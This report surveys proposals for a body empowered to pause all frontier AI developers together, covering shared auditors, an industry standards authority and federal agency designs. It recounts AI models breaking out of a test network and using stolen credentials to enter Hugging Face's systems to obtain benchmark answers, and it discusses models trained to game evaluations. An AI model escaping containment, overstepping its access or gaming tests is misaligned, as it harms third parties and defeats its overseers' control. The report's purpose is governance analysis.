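# Independent bodies with the power to pause all frontier AI developers at once

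## What a pause authority would do, and who can stop frontier AI work today

A pause authority would be a body outside the frontier AI developers with the power to make all of them stop some part of their work at the same time. These developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, with Chinese firms close behind. People have proposed giving this power to a shared auditor, an industry standards body, a government agency, an international organisation or a panel of scientists, but none of them has it today.

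A coordinated pause is a joint halt by several AI developers, with terms for ending it. Suppose developers A, B and C have all accepted rules under which a model's escape from its test network is a trigger, an event that starts the pause procedure. Before releasing a new model, A runs an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A's engineers give the model a task inside a computer network with no internet access to see whether it stays there, and it escapes. A neutral body examines A's records and rules that the escape was real and serious. All three developers must then stop training their next models, even though B's and C's models haven't failed any test. Work resumes once the body finds that certain conditions are met, for example that each developer has shown its test network is secure.

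The reason to stop A, whose model failed, is clear, and there are two arguments for stopping B and C as well. First, frontier developers train their models in similar ways, so a fault in A's model may well exist unnoticed in B's. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), reasons similarly about a real escape at OpenAI. It argues that every frontier company should act as if the escape had been its own, because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Second, if A stops alone, B and C take its customers and its lead, so A has a reason to play the failure down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes its title from this problem. The objection to both arguments is that stopping B is unfair, since B may have contained its models better and would lose months of work over another developer's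 mistake.

The 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the respondents did not have to say who decides that a capability is dangerous enough, or whether a finding at one lab should halt the others. A pause authority would exist mainly to settle those questions.

### One firm or all of them

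A government can stop a single developer without a pause authority, and in June 2026 the US government came close to doing so. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everybody, though its other models stayed available. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the apparent cause was a possible way round the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction by letter on 30 June, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude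 Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

An order against one company rests on evidence about that company's products, and its rivals can keep selling theirs. Ordering every developer to stop removes that advantage, but it also stops companies against which nobody has found anything.

The June episode also shows that "neutral" can mean independent of developers or independent of government, and a body could easily be one without the other. The Commerce Department does not answer to Anthropic or its competitors, but it does answer to the president. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) complained that much of the online commentary soon turned to guesses about the administration's motives. An auditor hired by the developers has the opposite weakness, since its clients pay its bills, and Bullock expects such auditors to compete at causing the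 least trouble.

### Four choices in every design

Anyone designing a pause authority has to decide what work a pause would stop, who it would apply to, whether it would be a recommendation or an order, and who could lift it.

An order to "stop AI development" is too vague to obey because it could refer to several activities. A developer can stop training new models while its staff keep using the finished ones. It can withhold a model from customers but keep working with it in-house. Or it can continue to train, release and use models, and only stop using AI systems for AI research, where they write code for the next generation of models. This last measure targets recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. The June order dealt with access and, as far as outsiders know, left Anthropic free to train a successor. A narrow stop disrupts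 less work than a broad one, but it only helps if it covers the right activity.

A pause rule must specify which developers it covers, because any it leaves out can keep working while the others stop. It can list companies by name, which is quick but goes out of date, or describe them, for example by the size of their training runs or by what their models can do. Descriptions are harder to agree on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills with foreign approaches by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on scope, and warns that such details have held up legislation before.

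Pause authorities could also differ in how binding their rulings are. In June President Trump signed an executive order under which the federal government may vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation is voluntary, according to Newsday. A body with such powers can advise developers and embarrass them. The Commerce directive of the same month was mandatory, and Anthropic complied the same day. Contracts in which developers promised one another in advance to obey a private body's ruling would fall somewhere between the two.

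How a pause ends matters as much as how it begins. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by the Center for AI Safety. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, but it names no one to certify that either condition has been met, so people could disagree in good faith for years about whether the ban was over. By contrast, one cabinet secretary could end the June directive with a letter. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so outsiders could not check the decision against any stated test.

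### How the question became practical in 2026

Alarm had been growing since the spring. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

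In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, on a cybersecurity benchmark in a closed-off environment. The models broke out, found a previously unknown vulnerability that gave them access to the open internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the activity with its own testing. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

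OpenAI had a warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). So a few employees on shift made the early decision about whether to stop. A pause authority could have helped at that moment only if someone had been required to tell it. The pause would also have had to cover internal tests. OpenAI was testing models it had already trained, so neither a ban on releases nor a halt to new training would have prevented the break-out.

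The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that a later swarm of agents, equally misaligned (pursuing ends its developer never intended) but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, within 6 to 12 months. He offers no calculation for this forecast. OpenAI acted on its own after the incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development. When Nolan wrote, at the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed this, and no outside body had the authority to decide it.

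On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it. The signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the missing technical and governance tools, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the wording. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.

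On 4 September, state lawmakers urged the developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, in a text on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). They said the framework would not replace government action. In an essay about a week later, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then setting common limits among developers in democratic countries, then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He specified that pacing does not mean halting model training. Altman and Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

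On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI). Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
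- an external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's signatories make each company responsible for its own technology, according to the text quoted at length in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). None of the four layers includes a power to halt work at another company, or an express power to halt work at all. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled, as Basu (2026) reads it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating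 ambition*.

The companies set deadlines for these promises on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form its monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is softer, as the companies "will aim" to have them meet by that same day, according to the White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and none of the deadlines requires the auditors to finish anything (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

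Three days before that meeting, Amodei published an outline for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline's principles include speed limits on AI-driven AI research, though he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Who can order a stop at present

Nobody can stop all frontier developers at once. Each developer can stop itself, as OpenAI did for a time in July. The strongest outside power anyone has used is the Commerce Department's, which worked on Anthropic. Nolan reported that OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 that same summer and offer the model in limited-access tiers, because officials saw abilities in it like those that had led to the Anthropic order.

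The department could perhaps send the June directive to every American developer at once, but the directive governed foreigners' access to finished models, so a developer with enough citizens on its staff might keep training new ones. Bullock describes the powers behind the directive as potentially legally questionable and never designed for anything like frontier AI, and objects that Anthropic got no due process. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wants a statutory process for it.

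No statute gives an independent body the power to pause all frontier AI developers at once. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, which Bullock describes as requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, submit to audits. The most developed federal proposal he discusses, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft when he wrote in the summer. It would let a federal agency license auditors and penalise a developer that refused to hire one. A developer that hired an auditor, opened its records and then ignored the findings might face no consequence.

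The White House task force has no clearer authority. Its leaders, headed by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, warned the companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first official meeting, on 15 October, discussed no new laws or rules. The meeting opened a 120-day window, closing in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may be unreceptive, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

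An American law would not stop Chinese developers from continuing their work in China, nor would a Chinese law stop American developers in the United States. The July signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools, including the means of governance, to control the pace of all frontier AI development. The United States has since taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which would let either government warn the other but give neither authority over the other's developers.

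## Developers binding themselves: a shared auditor or an industry standards body

Frontier developers could create a pause authority without waiting for a law. Each would sign a contract promising to stop certain work whenever an outside body ruled that any one developer's model had become too dangerous. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI describe how this could work. They would eventually like a law, but dangerous models might arrive before one passes, and they thought developers were more likely to sign a contract soon than legislators were to pass a statute.

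### The five steps

The scheme first requires evaluations of every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, manipulating people or developing biological weapons. A model fails if it shows too much of any such capability, but Alaga and Schuett don't specify the threshold. They want it to be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, yet low enough to catch every truly dangerous model, and they leave that balance to later research.

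When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and holds back research papers that would help others build the same thing. A developer can't restrict access to a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anybody may have a copy. Under the proposal, participating developers therefore keep the weights of frontier models private.

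The other developers then learn of the failure from the developer itself, a public announcement or a go-between, and stop work on their own similar models. The paper doesn't define "similar", which could refer to a model's architecture, size, training data or computing power. The definition largely determines how many developers have to pause. A failed test might stop only one company if the rule covers models of nearly the same design, but it would stop all frontier developers if the rule covers every model of about the same size.

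During the pause, the developer cuts the failed model off from outside networks, guards it against theft and investigates why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer through further training, and adds controls such as a staged release. The developer does most of this work itself, under an outside party's oversight. Alaga and Schuett doubt that rival developers could help, since they would see one another's secrets.

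Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. This threshold could be stricter than the one that started the pause, so a model that failed one set of tests would have to pass a harder and more varied set. The authors expect the other developers to want to restart sooner than the developer whose model failed. They also accept that whoever makes the decision will need some discretion, even though the scheme is based on tests.

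### Four ways to make the promise bind

The same five steps can rest on public pressure, on a contract among the developers, on contracts with one auditor, or on law.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who decides when work resumes | What binds a developer | How a developer could defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, an outside tester or both | Each developer for itself | Public pressure | Skip the tests, keep the results private or restart early |
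| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developers together | A contract among the developers, with penalties | Hide a failed test from the others, or keep working and pay the penalty |
| Shared auditor | One auditor for everybody | The auditor | Each developer's contract with the auditor | Show the auditor a different model from the one in use, or keep working and pay damages |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator, on the auditor's advice | Law, backed by fines | Lobby for weak rules, or count on a lenient regulator |

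Of the four versions, the industry has come closest to voluntary pausing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they do about them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that these policies "have weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other three versions. A developer that tests its own models can, even unintentionally, run the tests in a way that keeps the models under the threshold.

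A pausing agreement adds penalties, but it relies on competitors to monitor one another and take violations to arbitration. They may not do this, because accusing a rival invites scrutiny of the accuser's own conduct and takes time away from its business. The penalties could therefore go unused. An industry association might do better, because it can expel a member without a rival having to bring a claim. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, make a promise to pause a condition of membership.

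The paper favours the shared auditor for the near term, placing it close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer. It would have less reason than a developer to want a model to pass, and its access to the models would let it check, to some extent, whether a developer had stopped. Working through an auditor may also reduce the antitrust risk competitors face when they agree to limit their work.

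### A case under a shared auditor

Suppose developers A, B and C have hired the same auditor. Their contracts describe a test on ten well-defended computer networks, and a model fails if it breaks into three or more of them without human help. The auditor runs the test halfway through the training of A's next model, and the model breaks into five networks.

The auditor tells A, which has to halt the training run. It also tells B and C, as A agreed it could when signing. The notice has to name the test and say which models count as similar, but it can leave out how A built its model. In this case, a similar model is any model trained with at least half as much computing power as A's. B is training such a model and halts it. C's model has used only 45% as much computing power as A's, so the rules allow C to continue, although its model might fail the same test a month later.

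A discovers that its model picked up the skill from a collection of hacking exercises in the training data. It retrains the model without them, and the auditor tests the new version on twenty networks that the model has never seen. The model breaks into none of them, so the auditor lets A resume. B also needs the auditor's permission to resume, and would want to know how A fixed the problem, but A may regard the fix as a trade secret. Unless the contracts settle beforehand whether the auditor can share it, B could stay paused for longer than A, whose model failed the test.

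B might decide not to wait. Say its halted model will earn $2 billion if B finishes it on time, and the contract sets damages at $500 million. B can finish the model, pay the damages and keep $1.5 billion, minus any losses from the damage to its reputation. The auditor would probably notice, but in many countries it is difficult to make a company carry out a contract when it would rather pay damages. Alaga and Schuett propose tying the penalty to revenue, so that it rises with what a developer could gain by breaking the pause. They also suggest that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could use their terms of service to cut off a customer that keeps training during a pause. That would have little effect on a developer such as Google, which owns its data centres.

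The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident began in a test meant to draw out the models' hacking skills. Alaga and Schuett had compared such tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, and had warned that an irresponsible tester could increase the risk. A shared auditor, rather than OpenAI's on-call staff, would have decided whether to stop. But it would also have been running such tests on every developer's models, so a careless auditor could cause the kind of accident it is meant to catch.

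### Whether a shared auditor would work

There would probably be more than one auditor, because auditing is profitable and the big accounting firms often hire specialists and enter new markets. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that a single organisation, ARC Evals (now METR), could do the job, but they expected others to follow. A developer that can choose its auditor will be tempted to pick one just strict enough to look respectable and lenient enough to listen to the developer's own view of its model. Competing auditors might then loosen their standards to win clients, as Bullock expects.

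The authors allow for several auditors. A failure found by any one of them would start the pause, and different auditors might catch different faults. But the auditors would have to agree on a common threshold for different tests, and a developer that had fallen behind might want its auditor to trigger a pause so that it could catch up. Under the White House pledges that Stan lists, each of the six companies hires its own auditor. Even if all six picked the same firm, it couldn't act as a shared auditor until each company allowed it to notify the others of a failure and agreed to pause when it did.

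An auditor that orders a pause also risks a lawsuit from its clients over lost profits, and the developers could challenge both the reasons for the pause and the conditions for ending it. The contracts could limit the auditor's liability, but probably not enough to remove the worry, since a single ruling might cost a client billions. An auditor worried about its clients' reaction will hesitate in doubtful cases, where its judgment matters most.

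Developers could also cheat on the tests by training a model to pass without making it any safer. The paper proposes countering this with secret test questions and human testers who vary their approach. Or a developer could show the auditor one version and release another. The paper points out that the GPT-4 tested by outside evaluators differed from the version OpenAI released. An auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights and have the company that supplies the computing power check that the running model matches. But developers update their models all the time, and every update changes the fingerprint, so the auditor would have to retest constantly or let small changes through.

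Leading developers could also abuse the scheme to delay their rivals, by reporting a danger they don't believe in. Alaga and Schuett propose making the testing transparent and protecting whistleblowers, since a fake alarm would need the cooperation of several teams. This seems a reasonable safeguard against blatant fraud, but it is less convincing when a company chooses to read a borderline result in the most alarming way.

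During a pause, developers could also improve their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once when they return to large ones. The resulting jump in capabilities might be more dangerous than steady growth. The paper argues that a pause therefore has to restrict capabilities research as well as releases. It acknowledges that this research overlaps with safety work, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. It proposes limiting the data and computing power for safety work during a pause and capping the capability gains that work may produce. Someone would have to measure those gains at every paused company for as long as the pause lasted.

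The paper gave three replies to the fear that Chinese companies would catch up: pauses would be too short to matter much, American export controls kept advanced chips from Chinese developers, and those developers had little incentive to build frontier models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. Chinese firms are now close behind American ones, so the point about incentives no longer holds. The other two might still hold for a pause of some weeks, but they offer little reassurance if a fault takes a year to understand.

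Alaga and Schuett say the benefits of their scheme rest on "abstract plausibility considerations", since nobody had tried it. The shared auditor is still untried, and most of the drawbacks are equally untested.

### A consortium of evaluators and a common timetable

Another 2023 proposal, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, would bring developers and independent evaluators into one international organisation to fix problems in the market for testing. The paper's concerns are that there are too few kinds of evaluator, that they divide their effort badly among the possible risks, and that competition could lower standards. A consortium could divide up the work and stop a developer from shopping around for an easy test. But a failed test would stop work only if the members also agreed on who must pause and for how long, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

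One later proposal is to put all developers on the same timetable. The companies would train a new generation of models during the same period, within a common limit on computing power, and then submit them for testing. Only approved models could go on sale, and the next round of training would wait until testing was over. Every cycle would therefore include a planned pause, even if nobody had discovered anything alarming. A company would gain nothing by rushing its safety work to beat a rival by two weeks, because both would have to wait for approval. Companies would still compete on the quality of their models, and being allowed to sell them would be the incentive to comply.

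The timetable depends on computing power being a fair measure of danger. If a developer finds a much more efficient training method, it can stay within the limit and still end up with a model far beyond its generation. It could then use the model internally for research and never submit it. A regulator might also refuse to approve anything once every model was powerful enough to carry some risk. One safeguard is to free each model from the rules after two further generations, so that a wrongly rejected model is delayed rather than permanently banned. But if the regulator stopped the whole timetable, there would be no further generations, and the safeguard would never take effect.

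### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In 2026 three of the leading developers began to plan an industry body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who on 14 July proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that its funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry". He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for brokerage firms in the United States. The industry runs FINRA, which sets and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a federal agency.

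The idea quickly gained support in government. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick as supporters of the idea. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA.

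The version with federal oversight then stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology publication The Information. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

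Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after his call. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

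The fullest list of the new authority's duties includes supporting outside testing of models before release, writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spelling out how they should carry out promises they have already made, and setting qualifications for auditors. The working group hadn't settled whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubt it has the resources to keep up.

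That list doesn't include the power to pause anyone, and the founders haven't said what the authority could do to a member that ignored its standards. It could still supply much of what a coordinated pause requires: an agreed definition of a failed test, auditors whom everyone recognises, and a way to alert the other companies to an incident. But it lacks a promise from its members to stop. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) suggests that the body could let competitors coordinate on safety without any one of them having to slow down while the rest race ahead. This would be true only if its members accepted limits that applied to all of them.

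Membership is unsettled too. Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though the authority could add them later if their models became capable enough, under criteria it would write itself. So a pause might begin with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic while Meta kept training. Companies outside the founding group fear that the standards will keep them out of the market. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Both problems could occur together, since a small group can write rules that burden newcomers and still have no power over a large rival that declines to join.

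Some sceptics come from within the industry. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that founding another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to answer public worry. That suspicion is hard to dismiss until someone says what the authority could enforce.

By 6 December 2026, there were no reports that the organisation that was going to set auditors' qualifications had launched. Meanwhile, the White House accord gave the companies a different route. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the accord has each company check only itself. The auditors promised for the end of December may well be at work before the organisation exists.

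### How FINRA works, and what an AI version would need

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. It derives its authority from the SEC, which in effect delegates the daily oversight of brokers to it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA writes rules, licenses people who work in securities and monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading. Membership is compulsory, so a firm can't avoid a rule by resigning.

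FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. An industry governor must have a recent or current link with a member firm, while a public governor cannot have a material business relationship with any member firm. The SEC must approve new rules, and it can also add to or cancel existing ones. Once approved, a rule binds members with the force of law.

If FINRA's inspectors find that a brokerage has misled its customers, FINRA can investigate, bring a disciplinary case and punish the firm, at worst by expelling it. Because membership is compulsory, an expelled firm can no longer operate as a brokerage. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the SEC the system's "public backstop" because it supervises FINRA and keeps authority over the most consequential decisions.

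Under its founders' September plan, the Standards Authority would not have compulsory membership or a supervising agency. Google could resign, lose some goodwill, and continue training and selling models. The planned body therefore looks more like the Frontier Model Forum with additional duties than like FINRA.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, defends leaving government out, preferring independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Thomas wants a supervisor but shares the concern about political control, since the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. To protect the industry body from this, he would let only its board remove board members, most of whom would have no ties to the developers. Some critics of FINRA object to private organisations holding public power. The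 Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the newspaper published a case for abolishing such bodies a year earlier, but concludes that one may suit AI, which changes faster than federal agencies write rules.

Thomas's design is the most concrete of the FINRA-style plans. Membership would be compulsory for any organisation with a model trained using 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models reach today, and the supervising agency would update it. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. The body would pay engineers around $1 million a year, roughly what good ones earn in the industry. Thomas expects that members left alone would write only the minimum set of rules, so the supervising agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline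 and impose its own if their response was inadequate.

The body's staff would examine how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before use, even if only the developer's own employees would use it. The body could order extra tests for a borderline model. The supervisor would be responsible for suspending a model after release or imposing a large fine.

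These measures all apply to a developer that has broken a rule or whose model has failed a test, just as FINRA disciplines brokers that misbehave. Thomas doesn't propose stopping developers whose models have passed, but the body he describes could do so if its members wrote the pause into the rules beforehand. When the body announced that one member's model had failed a certain test, every member would have to suspend training of similar models until the body lifted the order. With the supervisor's approval, this rule would bind members like any other. Developer B from the earlier example could no longer treat $500 million as the price of continuing, because it would be breaking the law and could face a suspension. The rule would also have to keep the pause in force during appeals, which in Thomas's plan go from the body's board to the supervisor and then to the courts, so that B couldn't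 finish its model before the appeals ended.

Thomas thinks only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. As a stopgap, he suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements from antitrust claims. Federal agencies would then buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards. A developer that stayed out would lose its federal customers but could keep training during any pause the others agreed to.

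## A government agency with power to halt every developer

A federal law would bind even developers that decline to sign a contract. Meta could stay outside the planned Standards Authority and keep training, but it couldn't opt out of a statute. Congress could let an agency inspect a developer's models and records without the developer's consent, and fine it for lying about them. The agency's orders would apply to developers with their own data centres as well as start-ups that rent computing power. In the earlier example, Developer B could pay damages and still gain by finishing its model. Under a federal law, it would be defying a court if it finished the model, and its executives would risk punishment for contempt.

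An agency also answers to elected politicians. Congress can question its head in public, cut its budget or rewrite its powers, and a developer can ask a court to review its orders. Voters have no such control over a private auditor. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), made a version of this case in a September letter to the Senate's leaders, written with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations. The groups argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow, so the government should set binding safety standards and make independent audits compulsory. Karpf points to the money at stake. When Amodei published his call for pacing, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

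The secretive June order against Anthropic counts against this argument, because it came from a department of an elected government. Most proposals for an agency therefore try to give officials the power to stop a dangerous model while limiting how they use that power.

### Amodei's aviation model

Two days before that order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such a law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. His template was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before an American manufacturer can deliver it to airlines. He had previously favoured transparency laws, because rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought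 Claude Mythos had since put those dangers beyond doubt.

Under his plan, any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests or authorise private evaluators and inspect them. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

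The details are in a framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could act against such a company in four situations:

- the company hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
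- its outside evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator didn't get enough time or access;
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company statement with the same title as the essay, proposes penalties that depend on global revenue and rise with each repeated violation.

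Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for restraining the agency. One would let it act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of a model's risk. Another would require it to sue for each remedy instead of imposing the remedy itself. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, a provisional order could take effect immediately but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

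Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The reception outside the company was still unfavorable in December, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

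In between, Anthropic had shown members of Congress a much weaker draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met this test. OpenAI's models did evade its controls, but they did little damage, and Amodei himself estimated that the larger attack he fears was still months away, which is hard to call imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could even make it legally harder to stop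 a dangerous release than it is today.

Six weeks later Amodei asked for far more. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wants the government to be able to block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their commercial release. Decisions would follow "a well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary or secret judgments. In American law such a process usually means that officials disclose their evidence, hear the company's answer and give written reasons that a court can review. Because the power would cover internal use, the government could block tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

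Amodei's outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access), pacing, and a speed limit on AI-driven research in the form of a waiting period. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can add to. The October draft, by contrast, would have overridden some state laws. Under his outline, an agency's approval would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about both state laws and lawsuits.

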